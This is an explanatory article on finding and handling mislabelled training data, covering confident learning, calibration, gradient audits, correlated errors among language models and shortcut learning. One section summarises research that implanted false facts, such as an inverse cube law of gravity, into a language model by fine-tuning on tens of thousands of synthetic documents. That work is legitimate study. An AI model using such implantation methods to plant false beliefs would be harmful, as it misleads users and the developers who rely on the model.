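The last "dog" has a fox probability of 0.65, so it counts as a probable fox, and the last "fox" has a dog probability of 0.90, so it counts as a probable dog. The "fox" with a dog probability of 0.70 passes neither threshold. The simple detector would have flagged it, but this model routinely gives dogs a dog probability above 0.70, so that score is weak evidence of a dog.

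The method also uses the table to estimate the error rate. Only four of the five "fox" photographs have a probable class, so the method scales that row up by 5/4, and the one suspected error becomes 1.25. Adding the suspected error among the dogs gives an estimated 2.25 wrong labels in ten, or 22.5%.

The final step is pruning. By default, the method removes the two photographs whose label and probable class differ. Other versions remove as many examples as the estimated number of errors, starting with those that have the lowest label probability or the largest gap between the probabilities of the label and the rival class. The model then trains on the remaining examples, with extra weight for each class to make up for those removed.

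Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under certain conditions. The most important is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so every dog must be equally likely to be mislabelled as a fox, however foxlike it looks. The model's probabilities must also be accurate enough to keep each example on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold for dogs is 0.80 and an accurate model would give a mislabelled dog a dog probability of 0.90, the method would miss the mistake if the model underestimated that probability by more than 0.10.

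In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers corrupted 20% or 40% of the labels at random, making some confusions more common than others. The default method found 84 to 91% of the wrong labels, and 67 to 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The second figure is this high partly because the dataset had so many errors. In one setting with 20% corrupted labels, the method flagged 86% of the wrong labels and about 11% of the right ones. At the same rates, only about 20% of the flagged labels would be wrong in a dataset with 3% wrong labels. The actual drop should be smaller, because a model trained on cleaner labels makes fewer mistakes.

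Some of the method's mistakes on real data are easy to understand. A simple model of Amazon reviews suggested five stars instead of one for "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", because it could not recognise sarcasm. In ImageNet, many of the disputed class pairs overlap, such as "tub" and "bathtub". One kind of swimsuit, the maillot, appears as two separate classes, so even a careful labeller could not have determined which of the two labels was right.

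### What people found when they checked

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets and paid people to check the flagged labels. Five workers saw each example with its given label and the model's suggested label in random order. The researchers counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it.

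| Dataset | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 26% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 19% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 75% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 93 | 88% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% |
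| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 73% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% |

The average precision is 51%, but the range is so wide that the average is a poor guide to any particular dataset. The error rate explains part of the range, as expected from the formula. Confirmed errors make up 0.15% of the labels in MNIST, where precision was lowest, and about 10% in QuickDraw, where it was 75%. But they make up only 1% in 20 Newsgroups, where precision was 88%, so the error rate can't be the whole explanation.

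The false alarms included a sewing machine cropped so closely that only part of it was visible, and an aeroplane photographed from its cockpit. Even when a label was wrong, the model's suggestion was often wrong too. In ImageNet, a majority of workers preferred the suggestion for only 26% of the flagged photographs. For others, they thought both labels applied, thought neither did, or could not agree.

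These checks measure only precision, because nobody reviewed the labels that the method had passed. For ImageNet, experts therefore reviewed one flagged and one unflagged photograph from each class, where both existed. They spent about a minute on each label, compared with five seconds for the paid workers. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong.

The method had flagged about 109 of every 1,000 photographs. At the rates the experts found, about 45 of those 109 have wrong labels, and so do about 143 of the other 891, so recall is only about 24%. This figure is approximate because the experts saw equal numbers of photographs from every class. It also depends on what counts as an error. If only the labels that the experts would have replaced with the model's suggestion count, recall rises to about 40%, but precision falls to 18%.

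### Does more confidence mean better precision?

According to the formula, precision should rise with confidence if more confident predictions are more often right. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 640 examples from four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. Four language models, including GPT-4, judged each example with four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. In one example, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, and the text to check was "She is the nominee in 2016." The label was "inconsistent", but the models' average probability for "consistent" was 0.98.

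Two of the researchers then reviewed every disputed example without seeing the label or the models' answer. They agreed with the models on the Clinton example and on about 46% of all disputed examples. The share ranged from 28% in a paraphrase dataset to 62% in a dialogue dataset. When the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. That is close to the 74% the formula gives for 95% accuracy when about 13% of labels are wrong, which is the share the reviewers confirmed.

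The two reviewers initially agreed on only 76% of the examples, and on 93% after discussion, so their verdicts are open to dispute. Recall is unknown because they did not review any labels that the models had accepted. A higher confidence threshold can only lower recall, since it flags fewer examples.

The difference in precision determines whether it is safe to correct labels automatically. When there are only two possible answers, reversing a disputed label fixes an error if the label was wrong and creates one if it was right. Reversing every disputed label at 46% precision would add more errors than it removed, while at two thirds it would remove twice as many as it added. When Nahum and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, reversing labels that were disputed with high confidence worked better than deleting the examples.

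They also report that GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% once they had corrected the test labels. The 83% is probably too high, because GPT-4 was one of the models that chose which labels to review, so every correction moved a label towards the models' joint answer. Errors that the models shared with the original labeller stayed in the data and counted as correct answers.

### An audit that checked every label

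RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an audit in which seven students inspected every page over about two years. The audit found that 11.8% of the labels on the 40,000 test pages were wrong or too uncertain to settle. Because the students looked at all the pages, the audit gives a direct measure of recall.

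The researchers applied confident learning to the predictions of eleven models trained on the separate training pages. Depending on the model, it estimated that 2.0 to 6.0% of the test labels were wrong. Its precision was 40 to 57%, but with default settings its recall was only 10.5 to 22.8%. For comparison, the formula gives 72% precision and 95% recall when 12% of labels are wrong and the model is 95% accurate. The formula's assumption that errors are independent is clearly a poor one here, and recall falls furthest below the formula's figure.

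Recall is low partly because the method flags only confident disagreements. Flagging every label that differed from the model's top answer raised recall to 24–38%, with a precision of 38–53%. Even then, the models' top answers matched more than 60% of the wrong labels.

The classifiers agreed because they had learned the same mistakes from the training pages. The dataset's creators never defined the categories, and similar pages received similar wrong labels throughout. Of the pages labeled "letter" that the reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos. A recurring page that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" is usually labeled "advertisement". The test set contains 54 of these pages, and all 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every one. Confident learning could have disputed only the 11 that had a different label.

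LayoutLMv3, the model that agreed best with the original test labels, had the highest precision (57%) but the lowest recall (10.5%), so a better model is not always better at detecting wrong labels. If a dataset's errors follow a pattern, a stronger model may just learn that pattern more thoroughly.

Near-copies may have made this worse. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or a close match among the training pages, so the model's predictions for them were not fully out-of-sample. If a page and its copy have the same wrong label, a model that has memorised the copy will predict that label for the page too, and the error won't show up as a disagreement.

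The audit is itself uncertain because Larson and Leach had to write the missing definitions. Some labels are wrong only by criteria that didn't exist when the dataset was made. Recall was about as low for pages that had a correct category, so the many pages that fit no category don't explain the low recall.

Confident learning was still useful for deciding what to check first. Of the 4,719 pages with the most suspicious labels, 35 to 40% had wrong labels, compared with 11.8% of pages chosen at random. There were also 4,719 wrong or unsettled labels in total, so recall was 35 to 40% as well. Finding the rest would require reading many pages that the models had classified as labelled.

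### Calibrating the model first

If a model is 99% confident but only 90% accurate, its disagreements with the labels look much more reliable than they are. Calibration corrects this by adjusting the model's probabilities to match its results on held-out examples. It also corrects probabilities that are too low. If a filter gives a group of messages a 0.60 probability of being spam, but 85% of them are spam, calibration raises the probability to 0.85, and a correct "spam" label on one of those messages looks less suspicious.

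*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of correcting the model's output. Platt scaling passes the output through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls.

With two classes and a single model, neither correction reverses the order of two probabilities, so examples with the same label stay in the same order of suspicion, although some may become tied. The corrections do change how examples with different labels rank against each other. This matters when one class is rare, because models are often underconfident about it and a detector then flags its correct labels. In a collection of text messages that was 90% legitimate, the five most suspicious labels before calibration were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, the top five included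 two spam messages mislabelled as legitimate.

The researchers tested four detectors on 19 datasets labelled by crude rules, such as treating any film review with the word "pleasant" as positive. They removed the most suspicious examples and trained a new classifier on the rest. Calibrating the detectors with isotonic regression lowered the new classifier's test loss in 54 of the 76 comparisons and raised it in 11. Platt scaling lowered it in 56 and raised it in 8. Some gains were large. On one set of Amazon reviews, calibrating the confident-learning detector cut the loss from 0.59 to 0.35, close to the 0.33 achieved by removing every mislabelled example and no others.

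These results show that calibration leads to more useful training data, but Chibane and colleagues did not report precision or recall. The gain also requires some clean labels. When the held-out examples had the same kind of errors as the rest, calibrated detectors did about as well as uncalibrated ones. The clean set can be small, though. A few dozen examples helped, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds.

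Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024) address unreliable confidence differently in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*. They run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and combine the resulting probabilities with measures of uncertainty such as entropy. Their method beat ordinary confident learning on four image datasets, but the label errors were artificial, so the test doesn't show how well the method finds the kind of errors in RVL-CDIP.

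### Finding errors that the model has memorised

Disagreement disappears once a model has memorised its wrong labels. One remedy is dataset cartography, which Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020. It records the probability the model assigns to each example's given label after every pass through the data, then calculates the average and the variation. If a wrong label's probability rises from 0.05 through 0.08, 0.30 and 0.75 to 0.98, the final value shows no sign of a problem, but the average is only 0.43. An easy example might average 0.94. A low average does not prove that a label is wrong, because a difficult example with a correct label can have the same history.

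A related method, the area under the margin, takes the gap between the model's score for the given label and its highest score for any other label, and averages it over training. Both methods need training records that someone who receives a finished model may not have.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, describe a test that needs only the finished model and its training data. They call it the label-swap audit. It uses each example's gradient on the network's internal weights. With *q* again as the label probability, this gradient can be written as

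gradient = −(1 − *q*) × pattern,

where the pattern shows how the network's internal weights affect the label's score relative to its rivals. As the model memorises the label, *q* approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks towards zero. Dividing the size of each part by the total removes the shrinking factor. If the parts shrink from 0.40, 0.08 and 0.02 to a hundredth of those values, the proportions are still 80%, 16% and 4%.

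These proportions depend on both the input and the label. A cat labelled "dog" activates the network like a cat, but its label produces the error signal of a dog, so its proportions don't match those of typical dogs or typical cats. The audit averages the proportions for each label and finds the other class that the example most resembles. It then recalculates the example's gradient with that class as its label, and flags the example if the new label fits better than the old one. The audit needs no threshold, and it proposes the better-fitting class as a correction.

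The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with human-annotated labels, 40% of which were wrong. After 40 passes, the model had memorised 99% of the wrong labels, so looking for disagreements found only 1% of them. The label-swap audit found 72%, with a precision of 97%. The audit's proportions change as the network changes, but far less than the loss does. Between the second pass and the fortieth, the chance that a random wrong label looked more suspicious than a random right one fell from 0.98 to 0.76 when ranked by loss, but only from 0.99 to 0.97 when ranked by the audit.

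Confident learning remains competitive for anyone who can afford to train more models. In eleven tests with noisy image labels, it needed four extra training runs, which took about 23 minutes, while the audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images. The audit had better precision (94% against 85%), but confident learning found more of the errors. The share of labels that a method flags is

share flagged = *e* × recall / precision,

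so recall can be worked out from the other figures. Confident learning flagged 93% as many labels as were really wrong and the audit 74%, which implies a recall of roughly 79% and 70%. The same equation explains the low estimates for RVL-CDIP. With LayoutLMv3, 11.8% × 0.105 / 0.571 gives 2.2%, a figure that looks reassuring only because the method missed nine tenths of the errors.

The audit is much weaker on text. Across nine tests with language models that classified sentences or news articles, it ranked a wrong label above a right one 72% of the time on average. That is better than the 53% to 58% for other measures of the finished model, but far from reliable. The audit also tends to miss plausible mistakes. On CIFAR-100, it found 54% of the wrong labels that named an entirely different kind of object, but only 28% of those that named a similar one.

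Li and colleagues also changed 40% of the labels in certain classes to the label of a similar class, and the audit did very well. But they picked those images at random, so nothing in an image indicated that its label would be wrong. In RVL-CDIP, the same kind of page tends to get the same wrong label. A placeholder page labelled "advertisement" resembles hundreds of others with that label, so the audit would probably not flag it.

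### Label errors and conflicts with prior knowledge

A wrong label need not conflict with the model's prior knowledge, and a label that does conflict with it need not be wrong.

| | Conflicts with what the model learned | Doesn't conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong label** | 3012 + 2473 = 7143, for a model that can add | A wrong birthday for someone the model knows nothing about |
| **Right label** | A new office-holder's name, for a model trained before the election | A correct sum, for a model that can add |

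Wrong birthdays are a serious problem for a search based on disagreement. A model with no settled answer can't confidently disagree with the label, so its prediction looks like case B. The search will therefore find the fewest errors in the subjects the model knows least about, which are often the ones a developer wants to teach it.

Confident learning can still find such errors, because cross-validation compares each label with the rest of the dataset. Combining its results with the language model's disagreements from before fine-tuning could help a developer decide which labels to check. If the original model disagrees with a label but a copy trained on the other four fifths of the dataset predicts it, the label probably fits a consistent pattern in the dataset. That pattern may be a deliberate update, a new convention, or a systematic error like those in RVL-CDIP. If both models confidently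 disagree with the label, an isolated mistake is more likely. Someone still has to check the label against the facts, because two models that share most of their training can easily make the same mistake.

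## When is the label right and the confident model wrong?

A filter that removes examples where the model confidently disagrees with the label also removes some correctly labeled ones. These cluster where the model is mistaken, so the filter may remove every example that could have corrected a particular false belief. Losing the same number of correct labels at random would hardly matter, because a model can learn most patterns from slightly fewer examples.

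### Wrong answers from a model that knows the right one

A model can make a confident error even when it knows the answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors. They kept only trivia questions that the model got right six times out of six, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. Then they put each question in a new setting. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob, who only needs to pass a test, answers questions from a smarter student called Alice. The model now got some of the questions wrong, and the researchers measured how certain it had been of those answers.

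They set the threshold for certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, 10 to 40% of the wrong answers were above it. With Mistral 7B in the child's setting, about a fifth of the wrong answers began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5. With the instruction-trained version, about a fifth began with a token at 0.9 or more. Some of these errors remained when they grouped sampled answers by meaning before measuring entropy, and when they used a larger model.

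The errors were also fairly consistent. Of the questions that Mistral answered wrongly but with certainty in at least one of the two settings, 28% got such an answer in both. The overlap was 5% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. These figures are all shares of the wrong answers, which were much rarer than the right ones, so they don't mean that a model is usually wrong when it is certain.

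Suppose a fine-tuning example asks one of these questions in a child's voice and is labeled with the correct answer. The model gives the label little probability, so a filter would discard the example, even though the model only has to learn to give its usual answer in an unusual setting. Simhi and colleagues offer no remedy, but their procedure suggests a quick check, which is to also ask the question without the child's voice. If the model then agrees with the label, the disagreement came from the setting and the label should stay.

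### What instruction training does to confidence

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their instruction-trained versions on MMLU. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the probability a model gives an answer and how often such answers are right.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, instruction-trained |
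|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The training added 0.13 to the calibration error on average, and putting the question in chat format added another 0.03.

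Part of the cause may be how developers score their models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would earn *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when *p* was above one half.

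Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the model's own turn of a conversation or in the user's, and asked whether the answer was correct. Confidence was 16 points higher for answers in the model's own turn when measured by the probability of "true", and 27 points higher when the model rated its confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high". Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the calibration error by 0.10 with the first measure and 0.26 with the second.

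Someone checking labels could present both the label and the model's preferred answer as suggestions from a user. Otherwise, the model's answer has an advantage unrelated to whether it is correct.

A simpler option is to measure disagreement with the base model, where one is available. In the six pairs above, the base models were 4.8 points less accurate on average, but their calibration error was 0.06 instead of 0.22. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration even in base models with a billion parameters or fewer. But a small model can be well calibrated by being unsure of more answers, and it will then confidently dispute fewer labels of either kind.

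### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Asking a model the same question again doesn't always expose a confident error, because the model may repeat the wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 people in a graduate computer science course, who sampled 50 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples in 77% of the runs. The repeated answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was this consistent in 62% of runs, and its repeated answer was wrong in 36% of those.

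GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models get far more of these questions right, so the 48% is out of date. But the more consistent model was no more accurate, which should still worry anyone who filters by consistency. Reasoning step by step lowered mini's error rate at high consistency from 39% to 28%. Shuffling the options would also help, since part of the consistency came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

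Different models often make the same mistakes, which can limit the value of asking other models to check a label. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between them.

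A wrong answer key could produce the same pattern. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the true answer, and the benchmark will count it as a shared error. This effect will be largest for the most accurate models. Some of the 60% may therefore be label errors, but they can't be the whole explanation, because shared errors also appear where the labels are almost certainly right. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a correlation of 0.28 between models' errors on a curated set of simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two."

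Their paper also shows exactly how correlation matters. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent. If each has an error rate of 10%, that is 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured across their datasets, adds 2.25 percentage points. The total is 3.25%, more than three times the rate for independent errors.

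This greatly affects label checking, as in the earlier task with two possible answers, where 3% of the labels are wrong and each model is right 90% of the time.

| Who disputes the label | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|
| One model | 22% |
| Two models with independent errors | 71% |
| Two models with a correlation of 0.25 | 44% |
| Two models with a correlation of 0.39 | 37% |

A second opinion still helps, but with realistic correlations a label that both models dispute is more likely to be right than wrong.

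Choosing models from different families does little to change this. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, using probes to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9%. This is because, under the formula, a more accurate second model usually helps more than a more different one. In the example with 10% error rates, halving the correlation lowers the chance of a joint error from 3.3 to 2.1%, while halving both error rates lowers it to 1.4%.

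Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With *k* models and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With φ = 0.39, nine models count as 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 examples, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. In Kohli's tests, the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

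The average correlation between models' errors can even hide how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models answer questions of four equally common types. If all three get the first type wrong, and a different single model gets each of the other types wrong, then all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. If instead no model gets the first type wrong, and a different pair gets each of the other types wrong, then all three never fail together. In both cases, each model is wrong on half of the questions and the correlation between any two models' errors is zero.

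Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and then measures it. All 67 of Chen's models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and a wrong answer key or an overly strict grader could account for some of the failures. But a developer who removed labels only when every model rejected them would remove the labels for these 17 problems, whatever the reason for the failures.

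Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial remedy that needs no labels. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8 and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, and these contradictions proved that at least 2 to 11% were false.

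The remaining errors were consistent, with both models accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. Checking for contradictions can therefore rule out a model as a judge of a label, but it can't establish that the model is reliable. That requires evidence from outside the models, such as a calculator, a reference work or a person who knows the subject.

Kim and colleagues describe a related problem with models that grade other models. A grading model overrated less accurate models because it accepted mistakes it shared with them. It also underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it got wrong. Similarly, a model that checks labels written by people more accurate than it is should reject correct labels on questions it gets wrong.

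### When the conflicting examples are the lesson

Sometimes a developer trains a model to replace outdated or incorrect information, for instance after an election or the correction of a scientific error. Nearly every useful training example then conflicts with what the model learned earlier.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to overcome a strong prior. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others changed a recent event the model had read about or a technical detail, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. The most extreme contradicted basic science or history, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

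For each fact, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, in which the fact was true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. Then they tested whether the model used the fact in practical tasks, in estimates that depended on it only indirectly, and under pressure. In one test, they told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns.

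Most of the plausible facts survived all this, but the extreme ones were brittle. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text about gravity. Asking a model only one kind of question can therefore make a failed correction look successful.

The model's probabilities before training predicted the outcome well. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option and recorded the log-probability of the false one. This log-probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of success. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success much less well.

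This suggests that when the labels are known to be right, confident disagreement is better used to plan how much training a fact needs. The implanted belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The model had largely learned the more plausible facts by 10,000 documents, but it kept improving on the extreme ones. The extreme facts also needed more distinct documents. For one of them, the model gave the implanted answer 80% of the time after training on 40,000 documents, but only 50% of the time after the same number of steps on 2,000 documents.

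One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. When the researchers asked directly about such facts, training on documents of many kinds worked about as well as training on paraphrases of a single description. But the varied documents did much better when a question depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as one about safety rules in a commercial bakery. The model would most confidently predict something else where "450" appears in these documents. Entropy weighting would weaken training on that number but leave much of the surrounding text at close to full strength.

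All 24 facts were false or, for later events, contrary to what happened. A true correction should often be easier to teach, because the model's other knowledge is more likely to support it. For instance, correcting the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK doesn't require changing how any other word is spelled.

The reliability of a source had no noticeable effect on whether the model learned a claim. When Slocum and colleagues replaced fictional people and institutions in the documents with well-known ones, or removed all signs of authority, their success at implanting facts hardly changed. So a developer can't expect fine-tuning to favour a well-sourced correction over an invention, and has to verify the facts first. As a side effect of the training, models sometimes brought up the implanted fact when answering only distantly related questions. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this.

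### Exceptions that break a shortcut

A model can also be confidently wrong because it has learned an easy rule that usually works. Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of birds onto new backgrounds, was designed to encourage this. Its 4,795 training pictures include 1,057 waterbirds in front of water but only 56 in front of land. A classifier can do well by looking mainly at the background, but it will label a duck in a forest as a landbird with high confidence. A filter would then throw out the correct label, "waterbird", along with the best evidence that the background doesn't determine the species.

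Just Train Twice, a method that Evan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does the opposite. It trains a first model for a limited time, so that it learns the shortcut but doesn't memorise the exceptions. It then collects the training examples this model gets wrong and counts each of them many times when training a second model. If the first model misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land and each then counted 20 times, together they would count as much as 1,120 pictures, slightly more than the waterbirds on water.

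On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 72.6% with ordinary training to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. On celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 47.2% to 81.1%. The researchers used validation examples with known groups to choose settings such as the length of the first training run, so the method still needs some information about the shortcut.

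Just Train Twice assumes that the labels are right. If 1% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 48 examples would be mislabelled, almost as many as there are waterbirds on land. The first model would disagree with the labels on most examples in both groups, and the method would then give them the same extra weight when training the second model. It isn't safe to remove or emphasise confident disagreements until someone has separated the correctly labelled exceptions from the labelling errors.

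How quickly a network forgets an example can help distinguish mislabelled examples from rare ones. In 2022, Pratyush Maini and colleagues trained networks on one half of a dataset and then continued training on the other half. The networks soon forgot mislabelled examples from the first half but retained rare ones for longer. This makes sense if the second half contains many ordinary examples that resemble the mislabelled one but have a different label, and few that resemble the rare one. Dataset cartography can confuse the two because networks learn both late.

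The same reasoning suggests looking at an example's neighbours. A cat labelled "dog" has many cats around it, while a dog of an unusual breed may have few close neighbours of any kind. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) uses neighbours to decide when to trust an image classifier. It represents each image by an embedding, a list of numbers from a separate network, and accepts the classifier's prediction only if enough training images are close by. For one classifier, this achieved 45% of the largest possible gain in accuracy on pictures similar to the training set, and 21% on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

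Their experiment tests predictions rather than labels, but the same rule applies to labels. A confident prediction is a poor reason to delete a label when there are few training examples nearby. This rule would not protect every correctly labelled exception. If the embedding reflects the background as well as the bird, a duck in a forest will have many close neighbours, most of them landbirds, and will look just like a labelling mistake.

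### Labels on which people differ

For some tasks, careful people give different answers and there is no way to check which is right. Kohli had nine models judge pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair. Kohli chose 1,000 pairs, with equal numbers at low, medium and high disagreement. At least 80 of the 100 people agreed on the label for only 179 of these pairs.

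Most datasets keep one label per example, often from a single person. Suppose 60% of people would label a type of sentence pair "neutral" and 40% would label it "contradiction". In 1,000 such examples, about 400 will have the minority label. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares, so ordinary training teaches the model to give 0.60 and 0.40. If a filter removes the 400 minority labels, loss is lowest when the model gives "neutral" a probability of 1.00. A model trained on the filtered data will be more confident than the one that did the filtering, and if the developer uses it to check the next batch, it will give minority labels even lower probabilities.

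A well-calibrated model would not start this process, because with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 its entropy is 0.67 nats and it doesn't confidently disagree with a minority label. The danger comes from models that are more confident than people are. On 51 of the 1,000 pairs, all nine of Kohli's models disagreed with the majority label, and on 29 of those they all gave the same answer. "Contradiction" made up about half of the models' wrong answers on these 51 pairs, although it was the majority label for only 16.5% of the whole sample. A filter based on such a panel would sometimes remove majority labels and keep minority ones.

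Kohli notes that where people sharply disagree, the majority label may be just the most popular opinion, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible. But ambiguity doesn't explain why the models err together, because even on the 179 pairs with strong human agreement, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

The best remedy is to keep all the annotations and train on their proportions. If the shares are 0.60 and 0.40, the loss becomes

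−0.60 ln *p*(neutral) − 0.40 ln *p*(contradiction).

Training then teaches the model to stay uncertain, without treating 40% of people as wrong. Developers can still clean the data, because a label chosen by one person in 100 is probably a mistake. This approach does need enough annotators per example. With five, a view held by 20% of people will be missing from about a third of the examples (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A developer with a tight budget could collect extra annotations only for labels that differ from the model's predictions, before deleting any of them.

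The loss is worse if the minority mostly belongs to one group. For example, speakers of a dialect may find a message in that dialect friendly when most annotators find it rude. Removing the labels that contradict a model's predictions would then remove the speakers' judgements of the messages they understand best.

### Filtering out bias against a group

Filtering can also benefit a disadvantaged group, if the labels are biased against it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, adapted confident learning for this purpose. They argue that the ordinary version is poorly suited to it because it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the group. The ordinary version also tends to flag correct labels on examples that are unfamiliar to the model. Suppose 3% of labels are wrong in each of two groups, and a model is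 right on 95% of the first group but only 80% of the second, which is rarer in the data. By the formula for disputed labels, 37% of the labels the model disputes in the first group are wrong, but only 11% in the second. Removing every disputed label would discard about 5% of the correct labels in the first group and 20% in the second.

Zhang and colleagues' version trains two identical networks, one on each group, and has both evaluate the whole dataset. An example stays in the training set only if neither network's results mark its label as wrong. They also lower the thresholds, so that a few very confident predictions don't set a standard that less familiar examples can't meet. Before averaging, they replace each probability *x* with

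ln(1 + *x* + *x*²/2),

which shrinks high values more than low ones. A probability of 0.95 becomes 0.88, while 0.10 stays at 0.10. In the earlier example with ten photographs, this step would lower the threshold for foxes from 0.60 to 0.56. The method then subtracts a further margin for uncertainty. On artificial data with heavy bias, the adjusted thresholds reduced the final classifier's error from 3.6 to 0.9%.

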